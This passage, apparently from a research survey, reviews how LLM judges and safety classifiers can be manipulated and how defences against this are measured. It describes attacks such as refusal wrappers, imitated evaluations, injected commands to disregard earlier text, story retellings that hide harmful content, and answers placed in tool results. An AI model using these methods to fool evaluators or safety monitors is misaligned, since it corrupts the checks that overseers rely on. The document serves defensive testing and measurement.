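Letting the judge declare a tie isn't enough either. The prompt in that study explicitly offered ties and told the judges to be objective, but they almost never declared one on matched answers. Yagubyan found a similar mismatch with 29 pairs of good answers. The two answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges often picked a clear winner when they compared the answers.

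GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 pairs. GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, and the study randomised the order. A preference for its own writing could therefore explain the result just as well as a bias towards the first position, which is what Yagubyan calls it. Yagubyan acknowledges that this preference may explain part of the result.

Yagubyan recommends reporting scores alongside pairwise verdicts. When the two disagree, the winner may have been chosen for its style or position. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge to give consistent verdicts in both formats. Agreement between the formats is some evidence against ordinary errors, but the formats will also agree when an attack fools both.

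Ties can help an attacker as well as a defender. If a leaderboard counts a tie as half a win, turning a loss into a tie raises the attacker's position. Testers should therefore report separate counts of losses that became ties, losses that became wins and ties that became wins, along with the same counts for a neutral rewrite.

### Longer lists of candidates

A judge can also pick the best answer from a longer list. RobustJudge tests this with two to ten candidates and measures ASR@1, which is how often the attacked answer comes first. ASR@1 can fall on longer lists simply because any one answer is less likely to come first by chance.

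Suppose an attack fools the judge in a share a of trials, and in the rest the judge picks at random among K equally good candidates. Then

ASR@1 = a + (1 − a) ÷ K

If a is 30%, ASR@1 is 65% with two candidates and 37% with ten. The longer list looks safer, although the attack fools the judge exactly as often. A tester who knows that the candidates are equally good can recover the underlying rate:

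a = (ASR@1 − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

If the attacked answer is clearly the worst, a sound judge will almost never pick it by chance. ASR@1 then stays close to *a* at every list length, and a drop as the list grows would suggest that extra candidates protect the judge.

When a judge ranks three or more answers, its preference between two of them can depend on the others. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked the order of the other two. That order reversed in 7.1% to 10.5% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 13.5% to 17.0% when it came first. A developer who can enter several models on a leaderboard might exploit this by submitting a weak answer that makes another one look better.

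Splitting the list into pairs avoids that effect but can produce circular results. In the same paper, the two models preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% to 10.8% of cases. Pairwise comparison also takes more calls. Comparing 16 summaries in every pair and both orders takes 16 × 15 = 240 calls, while scoring each summary once takes 16. With 240 calls, an operator could score each summary 15 times.

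### A fair test of the two formats

A fair test would use the same answers, attack and decision in both formats. None of the three studies behind the dispute does all of this.

| Study | Same answers | Same attack | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Yes | No, each format had its own phrase | Yes, the rank among all candidates |
| RobustJudge | Yes | Yes | No, a rise in score against failure to pick the reference |
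| Tripathi and colleagues, MT-Bench | Not always, if the formats disagreed about which answer was losing | Yes | Partly, because ties are much more common with scores |

A tester could combine the best parts of these designs as follows:

1. Collect pairs for which the right verdict is known. Some should be equally good, some should differ slightly and some should differ a lot. Answers with checkable rules work well, because breaking one more rule makes an answer worse by a known amount.
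2. Judge every clean pair in both formats. Scoring both answers takes two calls, and so does comparing them in both orders, so the cost is equal.
3. Attack the worse answer, or a random one if they are equal, and use the same attacked text in both formats. Add a neutral rewrite of the same answer as a control.
4. Convert both results into a win, a tie or a loss for the attacked answer. Keep the decimals in the scores and treat small differences as ties. Choose the cut-offs on separate clean pairs so that both formats produce ties equally often.
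5. For unequal pairs, keep those that both formats judged correctly before the attack, and count how often each format then fails. For equal pairs, compare the attacked answer's wins with those of the neutral rewrite.

Step four stops one format from looking robust just because it produces more ties. If the judge's probabilities aren't available, repeated runs can provide estimates of them. Step five allows a McNemar test, since both formats use the same pairs.

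If the attack involves a search, the tester should run one search against each format with the same budget, then try both resulting texts in both formats. If the text optimised for scores works only on scores, but the text optimised for comparisons works equally well on comparisons, the formats are about equally weak, and an attacker only needs to know which one the operator uses. If neither search finds a text that works on comparisons, that is much stronger evidence for using comparison than the failure of a phrase designed for scoring.

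Evaluators should report results separately for equal, close and unequal pairs, because operators face different mixes of them. The top of a leaderboard consists largely of close rivals, so a judge is a poor choice there if style can sway it between equally good answers, even if it never prefers a terrible one. An exam marker needs to know whether a failing answer can pass. Evaluators can test this by comparison too, if the judge compares each submission with a sample answer that only just deserves to pass.

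## Checking whether results hold for other prompts and models

A flip rate or score inflation figure describes one model using one judge prompt. Operators reword rubrics, and they switch models when a provider retires the old one. Yagubyan therefore treats the model and prompt together as the judge. This is the safer way to read any robustness result, because changing either one can make a resistant judge vulnerable.

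### One attack, several templates

Li, Xu and colleagues tested three widely used pairwise templates in RobustJudge. The Vanilla template gives the judge a role, a task and an answer format. Google Vertex adds grading criteria and a request for an explanation. Arena-Hard has all of these and also requires the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two submissions. The researchers then built a fourth template to resist attacks.

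Four open models judged translations in six language directions. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the reference (P-ASR) under the attack that imitates a finished evaluation.

| Judge model | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
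| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

Switching from the Vanilla template to Arena-Hard raised the rate on Mistral from 37.5% to 96.25% but lowered it on Llama from 6.67% to zero. Llama was the most resistant of the four models with Arena-Hard and the most vulnerable with Google Vertex, where its rate was 73.33%. Among the three existing templates, Vanilla was safest for Qwen and Mistral, and Arena-Hard was safest for OpenChat and Llama.

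Every rate in these results is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests 120 pairs, each judged in both orders. The differences are far too large to be chance in a sample of that size. Position bias can't explain Mistral's 96.25% either, because at that rate the judge must have failed in both orders on at least 92.5% of the pairs. Arena-Hard doesn't simply confuse Mistral, because Mistral with Arena-Hard failed to choose the reference only 1.67% of the time when the attack was fake reasoning. However, the imitated evaluation may have stopped Mistral from giving any verdict, which P-ASR also counts as a failure.

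The template also affects which attack looks strongest. In RobustJudge's main comparison, the combined attack ranked first on all four judges. But in the template results, it ranked first in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and existing template, while the imitated evaluation on its own ranked first in 7.

### Two scores for the combined attack

The size of the combined attack's effect also differs. Its P-ASR on translation is 51.06% in the main comparison. In the template results, its average over the four models is 19.6% with Vanilla, 24.7% with Arena-Hard and 26.9% with Google Vertex. Li, Xu and colleagues don't explain the gap.

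The main comparison may have used another template, other models or a larger sample. Its results are also labelled "projected effectiveness", so they may include some adjustment. The comparison of tasks provides a third figure, but it doesn't settle the matter. Translation has an average P-ASR of 35.3% over three attacks and four judges, while the corresponding averages for the three existing templates are about 19% to 25%.

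Anyone quoting the 51% figure should therefore say that it comes from the main comparison. The lower figures are more useful to an operator because they are for named models and templates.

### A prompt tuned to resist attacks

To build the fourth template, Li, Xu and colleagues divided judge prompts into six components, such as the role, the criteria and the answer format. They started from Arena-Hard and used coordinate ascent, trying alternatives for one component while holding the others fixed, keeping the version with the lowest P-ASR, and then moving on to the next. They ran three rounds with one model (OpenChat), one attack (the imitated evaluation) and one language direction (Chinese to English).

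The tuned template made some models much more resistant. Mistral's average P-ASR over three attacks fell from 61.67% with Arena-Hard to 17.50% with the tuned template, and Qwen's fell from 15.42% to 3.61%. But the average rose from 2.08% to 6.11% on OpenChat, the model used for the tuning. On the attack used for the tuning, OpenChat's rate rose from 3.3% to 14.2% (from 8 to 34 of 240 comparisons). The paper's claim that its template consistently outperforms the existing ones is therefore wrong for OpenChat, where the template beats only Vanilla.

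A search that keeps the best version at each step shouldn't end up worse than it started on the examples it used. The most likely explanation is that the new wording suited Chinese–English pairs and did worse on other languages, including Yoruba. Separate rates for each language direction would show whether this happened.

The reason the template helped Mistral is also unclear. It may help that the judge first writes its own translation to compare the submissions with, but Arena-Hard has the same step and Mistral was almost defenceless there. Perhaps the imitated evaluation no longer matched the template's layout. If so, an attacker who saw the new template could write a new imitation, as happened with the null model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Li, Xu and colleagues kept the attack texts fixed, so their results can't rule this out.

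The new template also improves the average more than the worst case. Against the combined attack, the average rate over the four models is 19.6% with Vanilla and 12.5% with the new template. Mistral has the highest rate with either template, and its rate falls only from 42.5% to 38.3%.

### Changing the wording of a rubric

The wording of the rubric can matter as much as the layout. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini two rubrics for judging harmful replies. The refusal wrapper flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts under the first rubric and 1.7% under the second, which is shorter and includes instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and grade only actionable harmful content.

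The first rubric already included an instruction to judge content rather than tone and a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is unsafe, so adding a warning is not enough. The published flip rates imply that GPT-4o-mini labelled about 260 of the 300 refusals correctly with each rubric, so the second wasn't simply harsher. But the two prompts differ in length, role, definition of harm and treatment of tone, so the comparison can't identify which change helped. Both rubrics were also tested with the same wrappers, and a different wrapper might work better against the second.

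The wording of a judge's prompt changes its verdicts even when nobody is attacking. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they had the judge assess each claim in a reply separately or asked for one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts to judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests.

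The reported jailbreak rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or persona moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. The rankings of the safest and least safe models barely changed, but models in the middle often swapped places.

Most of the variation between prompts came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. The rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful is debatable, so small changes in the prompt's wording can change the judge's verdict. A tester who works only with replies about hacking would see a much smaller effect, 3.5 points in this study.

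Quality judges' preferences can also change with the prompt. Yagubyan had two judges compare answers to ten questions under two prompts, one of which asked for a step-by-step evaluation. The preferred answer differed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question combinations (exact 95% interval: 9% to 49%). Some of these changes may be noise on pairs of answers that were close in quality.

A judge may also fail to follow a new rubric. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information in the prompt, but rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they already treated as safe. A content-only rubric may have worked for GPT-4o-mini partly because the rubric's definition of harm already matched the model's. An operator with an unusual policy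 can't assume that the judge will follow it, even when no one is attacking the judge.

### Differences between judge models

Some models are much easier to manipulate than others, even when the rubric and replies are the same. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the refusal wrapper that worked well on GPT-4o-mini flipped only 3.5% of DeepSeek-Chat's correct verdicts, 0.7% of Qwen-Plus's and 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

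The two dedicated safety classifiers in that study differed just as clearly. The university-course claim flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts but only 0.3% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's. It flipped only 1.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, so a tester who chose wrappers by trying them on GPT-4o-mini might have dropped the one that worked best on Llama Guard 4.

The two classifiers differed in their policies and token limits as well as their models. Llama Guard 4 applied its built-in policy and could write up to 20 tokens. The second classifier received the first rubric as its policy and could reason for up to 4,000 tokens before answering. Any of these differences could have made the second classifier more resistant.

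In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) compared four open safety classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. A language model retold each reply as a story, and a person who hadn't seen the original labels confirmed that the harmful ones were still harmful. In separate tests, the researchers added harmless text to the original replies. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful replies each classifier missed.

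| Classifier | Original | Retold as a story | Long harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 14 | 45 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 50 | 50 |

WildGuard was the most accurate classifier on the original replies and the least accurate under attack, when it labeled every reply safe. The HarmBench classifier was the most robust to text added before and after a reply, but when that text was longer, it missed up to 94% of the harmful replies. It also missed three times as many harmful replies when they were rewritten as stories, even though the stories weren't designed to fool it. A tester who relied on only one column of this table would choose the wrong classifier for the others.

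RobustJudge's comparison of ten judge models also has no clear winner. JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, had the lowest mean attack success rate over seven attacks, at 62.26%, but the most effective attack against it succeeded 95.83% of the time. GPT-4o had the smallest mean score inflation after correction for content (iSDR), despite an attack success rate of 71.26%. Attacks on GPT-5 had a high success rate but changed its scores little. Given the flaws in attack success rate, iSDR is the better measure here.

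| Judges | Mean attack success rate | Mean iSDR |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 75.63% | 0.133 |
| Models trained to judge | 75.50% | 0.277 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 76.67% | 0.246 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 62.26% | 0.170 |
| GPT-5 | 82.82% | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.10% | 0.256 |

Training a model to judge doesn't seem to protect it, since attacks raised scores from such models about twice as much as those from general-purpose models. The larger JudgeLM resisted attacks better than the smaller one, but that compares only one pair of models. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, Gemma-3-27B was about as easy to attack as Gemma-3-4B. Reasoning ability didn't guarantee resistance either. A command to disregard earlier text produced an iSDR of 0.86 on the reasoning model gpt-oss-120B, equivalent to 8.6 points on a ten-point scale.

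The result for gpt-oss-120B also shows that a model's name can be a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation. It was among the easiest judges to manipulate in RobustJudge, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, from the same line of models, resisted every wrapper used by Zhou and colleagues, though the two studies used different tasks, prompts and attacks. Differences between models can also depend on the task. On mathematics, average P-ASR ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

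### How a missing cell can reverse a comparison

Zhang ran a second experiment with three judge models, but the prompts differed between models. GLM-5's judgments gave the highest average jailbreak rate (14.2%), followed by MiniMax M2's (8.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's (7.9%), so Sonnet looks the most lenient.

Sonnet used all 12 prompts in Zhang's main experiment, which allows a fairer comparison. For each other model, the table gives Sonnet's average rate on the prompts that model used, calculated from the published results.

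| Prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Third wording of every type | 17.0% | GLM-5: 14.2% |
| First two wordings that ask for an overall verdict | 11.6% | MiniMax M2: 8.6% |

With the same prompts, Sonnet was stricter than both. It had looked lenient because the second experiment ran it with the prompts that produced the lowest rates. Zhang warns that this design partly mixes the effects of model and prompt. A robustness test can easily have the same problem if each model runs with its developer's recommended template.

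### Which attacks transfer

The short phrases that Raina and colleagues learned on FlanT5-3B transferred to Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, but not equally well. Phrases meant to raise scores for the continuity of a conversation worked very well on all three. Phrases meant to raise scores for overall quality worked less well on the more powerful models, and results for summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, perhaps because the later words in longer phrases exploited quirks of FlanT5. The researchers tested transfer only for scores, not for comparisons.

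Al Masoud and colleagues describe stronger transfer in their survey. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. An attacker can therefore sometimes use a small open model to prepare an attack without querying the commercial judge. But GCG's strings transferred poorly, so transfer depends heavily on the attack method.

A study of image judges shows most clearly how attacks weaken as the target model differs more from the one they were designed for. Wang and colleagues made tiny changes to 750 images to raise the scores that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave them, then showed the altered images to a larger Qwen model and to GPT-5. The table gives the average rise in score, on a scale of 0 to 100, under three published grading methods.

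| Grading method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (source) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEScore | 11.2 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.70 |
| Method of Hwang and colleagues | 13.0 | 3.6 | 0.02 |

The commercial models' scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.70 points, which hardly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the attack transfers robustly to them. Random noise added to the images raised the larger Qwen model's scores by 0.21 to 0.78 points with the same methods. Without a noise control on GPT-5, there is little reason to think the attack had any effect there.

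The attack did transfer to some specialised evaluators. It raised PerspectiveVision's average safety score from 26.5 to 60.7 and LLaVA-Reward's from 34.8 to 61.7. Both evaluators were built on the same family of models that the researchers used to create the attack. The score from a quality evaluator with a different base model rose by only 6.9 points. This suggests that a specialised judge can inherit weaknesses from its base model, so an operator should find out what that model is and include it in the test.

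An attack's failure to transfer is weak evidence that the target resists manipulation, because the target may have a different weakness, as GPT-4o-mini did. Only a new search for attacks against the target can show whether it has one.

### Items that many judges get wrong

Judges may also share mistakes that no attacker has to search for. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by leaving out one of four judges at a time and scoring it on the replies that the other three all got wrong. Three of the four judges were right on only 17%, 23% and 30% of these replies, compared with 51% to 59% of the whole balanced set. The researchers conclude that replies that are hard for some judges are also hard for others.

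That conclusion is probably right, but a shared tendency to answer "harmful" could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose each judge marks 80% of harmful replies and 70% of harmless ones as harmful, and the judges' errors are otherwise independent. Each judge is then right on 55% of a balanced set. But a fourth judge would be right on only 31% of the replies that the other three all get wrong, because almost all of those replies are harmless. Separate results for harmful and harmless replies would show how much of the drop comes from replies that are hard for every judge.

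The researchers released JudgeStressTest, a test set of 971 difficult replies, each labelled correctly by at most one of the four judges. Those four judges score low on it because of how the replies were chosen, but the set is a useful check for new judges.

Newer judges can lean in the same direction. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) compared three of them with human ratings of replies from two models.

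| Model that wrote the replies | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 95% | 85% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 85% |

All three judges reported more successful jailbreaks than people did. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, so the sample may have been as small as 20 requests. The judges' totals were similar, but they may have made different mistakes. For GPT-5's replies, the figures show only that all three wrongly reported success on at least 5% of requests.

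By contrast, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that models with different architectures make less similar errors when someone injects instructions. Both findings could be true, since an injected command may exploit one model's training, while a long, scholarly reply may mislead almost any judge. To find out whether two judges share a weakness, a tester should therefore count the items that both judges get wrong for each type of attack.

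### Possible causes

Researchers have measured large differences between prompts and models, but have done much less to explain them. The table lists plausible causes and how well the tests distinguish each one from the others.

| Possible cause | Relevant evidence | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the added text | ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful replies with harmless text after them, but more with text on both sides | Partly |
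| Output format | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b could reason at length, while the judges it outperformed answered in a few tokens | No |
| Priority given to the operator's instructions | A request for a "safe" verdict barely affected four classifiers but fooled a general 8B judge | No |
| Training data | Image evaluators were vulnerable to attacks made on related models | Partly |
| Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens | Emojis inside words made harmful replies harder to detect | Partly |
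| Task | The same judges failed more often on summaries than on mathematics | Yes, but without clean pairs for comparison |

The evidence on instructions, from Eiras and colleagues, fits the idea that a classifier trained only to output a label is less likely to obey commands in the text. But the general judge also differed in its training data and prompt, so the idea remains untested.

Testing a cause means changing one thing at a time. To test output format, for example, a researcher could keep the same model, rubric and attacked replies, and change only whether the judge gives its verdict before or after its explanation. To test position, they could move the same added text from the end of the reply to the beginning. Zhou and colleagues didn't vary the position or length of their wrappers, and their two most effective wrappers each combine several elements.

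Such experiments would also help operators decide what to retest. A new rubric probably won't remove a weakness caused by tokenisation, but a new template might remove one caused by the layout, at least until an attacker adapts.

### Tests on newer judges

Most attack studies use small or older judges. The general-purpose judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were small or mid-tier models in their developers' ranges, and RobustJudge's template results come only from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

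Studies of newer models usually cover only part of the question. Zhang varied the prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't test attacks. RobustJudge attacked GPT-5 but left it out of the comparison of templates. *MUSE* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same prompt and the same 190 conversation turns. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but GPT-4o marked 12.1% as full compliance with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 marked only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements over full compliance, GPT-4o was the model that chose that label. Without human labels, the study can't show which model was right, but it does show that upgrading the judge can cut a reported rate by more than half when the replies haven't changed.

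The newest judge tested against attacks is GPT-6 Astra. In the moderation test by Li, Huang and colleagues, commands rarely changed its verdict, but adding a question about motives often did. Capable models therefore seem to be vulnerable to different attacks, so the failure of older attacks is little evidence of how resistant they are. None of these studies tests several prompts and several current models with attacks optimised for each combination of prompt and model.

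### A transfer grid

A tester can cover all three by arranging prompts and models in a grid and treating each combination as a separate judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used this layout to measure accuracy, combining 37 models with five types of prompt and comparing the verdicts with known labels. That study used fixed datasets, so a robustness test has to add a search for attacks.

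A practical version has six steps:

1. Choose the prompts. Include the one in use, two rewordings with the same meaning, and one with a different layout.
2. Choose the models. Include the one in use, its likely replacement, another size from the same family, and a model from a different developer.
3. Collect clean verdicts in every cell, using the same items. Record accuracy and missing verdicts before running any attack.
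4. Run the same fixed attacks in every cell.
5. Search for a new attack in each cell, with the same budget and access. Rewrite any imitation of the template to fit that cell's prompt.
6. Try every optimised text in every cell, on items that no search has used.

For a text optimised in cell i and tested in cell j, the transfer rate is

T(i, j) = correct clean verdicts in cell j that the text flips ÷ all correct clean verdicts in cell j

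When i and j are the same, this is the result of the cell's own search. The other results measure transfer. A cell's final score should be its highest rate from any text, because its own search sometimes stops early and misses an attack that another cell's search found.

The made-up results below show why step five matters. The first column of rates uses text optimised for model A with the current prompt, and the second uses text optimised for each cell.

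| Judge | Text from model A, current prompt | Text optimised for this judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, current prompt | 40% | 40% |
| Model A, new prompt | 4% | 36% |
| Model B, current prompt | 10% | 12% |
| Model B, new prompt | 6% | 32% |
| Average | 15% | 30% |
| Worst case | 40% | 40% |

A new search for attack text recovers almost all of the attacker's success against model A with the new prompt, although the prompt appears to solve the problem when tested with the old attack text. Model B with the current prompt is the best choice, even though it looks worse in the first column than either model with the new prompt.

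The average flip rate depends on which cells the tester includes, so adding three easy rewordings can make a model look more robust. Adding them doesn't lower the highest flip rate, but the highest measured rate tends to be too high because chance errors affect which cell comes out worst. If 12 judges all had a true flip rate of 10% and the tester measured each on 200 independent items, the highest measured rate would be about 13.5% on average. Retesting the worst cell on new items corrects for this.

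Zhou and colleagues found that all eight of their judges agreed on only 55.5% of the unmodified replies. Limiting a test to items that every cell judges correctly would discard many of the harder ones, but using each cell's own correct verdicts means comparing cells on different sets of items. Reporting both results shows whether the choice affects the conclusions.

Searching for attack texts accounts for most of the cost. With four prompts, four models and 200 items, running ten fixed attacks and collecting the clean verdicts takes 35,200 calls. Trying 1,000 candidates on 20 items each to find one reusable text for every prompt-model pair takes another 320,000, and testing all 16 texts on all 16 pairs takes 51,200. An operator with a smaller budget can start with three pairs: the current judge, the same model with a reworded prompt, and the planned replacement model with the current prompt.

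## Measuring whether a defence helps

A defence can stop attacks by making the judge reject more answers. A test of a defended judge therefore has to include honest answers as well as attacks, and should record how much the defence costs to run.

### Eight defences in RobustJudge

Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight defences on judges of translations. Three are detectors, which give each answer a suspicion score before the judge receives it and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. The other five try to prevent manipulation by changing the judge prompt or how the answer appears in it.

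Each defence gets two percentages. Residual attack success (eASR) is the attack success rate that remains with the defence in place. Benign utility retained (BUR) is how much of the judge's normal behaviour on honest answers survives. A third figure, BDR, gives equal weight to the attacks that still succeed and the utility lost:

BDR = [eASR + (100% − BUR)] ÷ 2

A lower BDR is better.

| Defence | How it works | eASR | BUR | BDR |
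|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model rates as improbable | 27.71% | 43.33% | 42.19% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Does the same for a few sentences at a time | 21.68% | 40.00% | 40.84% |
| LLM detector | Uses a separate model call to look for an attack | 27.33% | 66.67% | 30.33% |
| Re-tokenisation | Splits the text into different tokens | 16.79% | 29.67% | 43.56% |
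| Delimiters | Put markers around the answer | 61.10% | 93.40% | 33.85% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the judge's task after the answer | 63.81% | 92.20% | 35.80% |
| Added instruction | Tells the judge to guard against manipulation | 61.79% | 92.97% | 34.41% |
| StruQ, adapted | Separates instructions from the answer and removes reserved markers | 59.81% | 84.10% | 37.86% |

Re-tokenisation stopped the most attacks but also did the most damage to honest evaluations. Delimiters, the sandwich defence and the added instruction left honest scores mostly intact, but attacks succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often than with no defence. StruQ lowered attack success by 6.49 percentage points on average, but the effect varied so much between language directions that it could be chance. The original StruQ also retrains the model to respect the separation between instructions and data, which this test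 left out.

The five prevention methods need no extra model calls, while the LLM detector needs one per answer. The perplexity filter scores the answer and the reference, and the windowed version scores the reference and every five-sentence window of the answer.

For a detector, BUR is the share of honest answers that the detector lets through, while for a prevention method it measures how well the method preserves the judge's clean scores. An operator can send a blocked answer to a person, but a distorted score may enter the results without anyone noticing.

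The detectors' BUR figures may also come from only 30 answers each. The figures match 13, 12 and 20 out of 30, and their standard deviations match five answers in each of the six language directions. If so, the 95% Wilson interval for the LLM detector's 66.67% runs from 49% to 81%.

### No defence scores about as well as the best one

The results also include how far each defence lowered attack success. Adding that reduction to the residual rate gives the rate without a defence. For re-tokenisation, this is 16.79 + 42.94 = 59.73%, and six of the other seven defences give the same total. (StruQ has its own baseline of 66.30%.)

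An undefended judge keeps all its utility by definition, so its BDR is (59.73 + 0) ÷ 2 = 29.9%. That is slightly better than the LLM detector's 30.33% and clearly better than the other six defences that share this baseline. StruQ also does worse than its own baseline, which has a BDR of 33.2%.

The difference in BDR between the detector and no defence is too small to matter. If ordinary noise reduced the undefended judge's utility by just 1%, its BDR would be 30.4% and their order would reverse. Li, Xu and colleagues single out the detector for its low BDR, but a judge with no defence does equally well by that measure.

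The BDR of doing nothing also depends on the attacks. If the attacks succeeded only 20% of the time without a defence, the BDR would be 10%. A defence that stopped all of them would then have to keep more than 80% of utility to do better than no defence. BDR values from tests with different attacks are therefore not comparable.

### Setting the weights

Equal weights make sense only if attacks and honest answers matter equally in total. With *w* as the weight on attacks, the general formula is

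risk = w × eASR + (1 − w) × (100% − BUR)

A defence beats doing nothing when

w > utility lost ÷ (utility lost + fall in attack success)

The LLM detector lowers attack success by 32.40 points but also lowers utility by 33.33, so it helps only if *w*, the weight given to attack success rather than utility, is above 51%. Re-tokenisation helps only if *w* is above 62%, and it beats the detector only if *w* is above 78%. The delimiters, the sandwich and the added instruction don't help at any weight, because all three raised attack success.

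If a successful attack and a mishandled honest answer do equal harm, *w* is the expected share of submissions that contain an attack. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 submissions and 50 of them contain an attack.

| | No defence | LLM detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 30 | 14 |
| Honest answers blocked | 0 | 317 |

The detector prevents 16 manipulations but blocks 317 honest answers, so it is worth using only if a successful attack does about 20 times as much harm as blocking an honest answer. That may be true for a filter for dangerous content, but it seems unlikely for an exam. If a person reviews everything the detector blocks, a false alarm only takes some of the reviewer's time, but here the reviewer would have to read about a third of all submissions.

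A detector's threshold is also adjustable. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks and more honest answers, so the percentages of each blocked describe the detector at only one threshold. To compare detectors, a tester can set each one to accept the same share of honest answers, such as 99%, and then measure how many attacks still succeed.

### Presenting the answer as a tool result

Chat models receive text under labelled roles. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank system messages above user messages and give no authority to the results of tools such as web search. Gros and Gleave (2026) expected that a judge would be harder to manipulate if its prompt presented the answer being judged as the output of a made-up tool, and they tested this in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*.

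The study compared five prompt layouts on seven models and three tasks: marking school mathematics, scoring MT-Bench answers and choosing between two answers. The first layout put everything in a single user message. The second moved the judge's instructions to the system message, and the third also put the answer being judged in a tool result. The last two added a warning not to trust that answer.

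The researchers ran 18 searches against each combination of model, task and layout. Each search had seven rounds, in which an attacking model proposed or revised a text that replaced the whole answer and had to be the same for every question. After each attempt, the model received the text's success rate on 20 questions and some of the judge's replies. The researchers then tested the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

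Using a tool result made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one. The other 30 were unclear. The effect was strongest in mathematics. The table shows the average attack success in mathematics for four of the judges.

| Judge | System message | System message with warning | Tool result | Tool result with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
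| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |

The warning almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in the ordinary layout but didn't help when the answer was in a tool result. Across all models and tasks, warnings clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3. RobustJudge's added instruction failed on average, but a warning is easy to add and evidently works for some judges, so it's worth testing on the judge in use.

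Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn to trust tool results because those results are usually accurate in training. Many of the successful texts claimed that an earlier check had already confirmed the answer, a claim that is more believable coming from a tool. The study didn't test this explanation.

The study's checks on honest answers exposed a result that would have been misleading. On MT-Bench, using a tool result seemed to lower attack success on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 91% to 61%. But Haiku often wrote its scores in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, and how often this happened depended on the layout, so the researchers excluded those results.

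The program also took the first score it found in a reply, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to quote a 10, even if the judge then gave a 1. When the researchers repeated the searches with a program that read the last score, attack success often fell sharply, though it was still significantly higher with tool results in 11 of 18 comparisons. Reading the last score is free, so operators should make that change before paying for a more elaborate defence.

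Gros and Gleave report an earlier test of the same idea, in which the developers of a defence called SecAlign put untrusted text in a dummy tool result and measured an attack success rate of 1%. That test used only GPT-4o-mini and a simple fixed command, and the task wasn't judging. The newer study differs in all these respects, so the search alone may not explain the gap between the results. Still, the 1% is little guide to how well the defence would work against an attacker who revises the text.

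### Committees of judges

Maloyan and Namiot combined several judges into a committee that took the majority verdict or median score. Their adaptive search succeeded 26.8% of the time against committees of five different models and 19.3% against committees of seven. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports 39.4% for committees of three.

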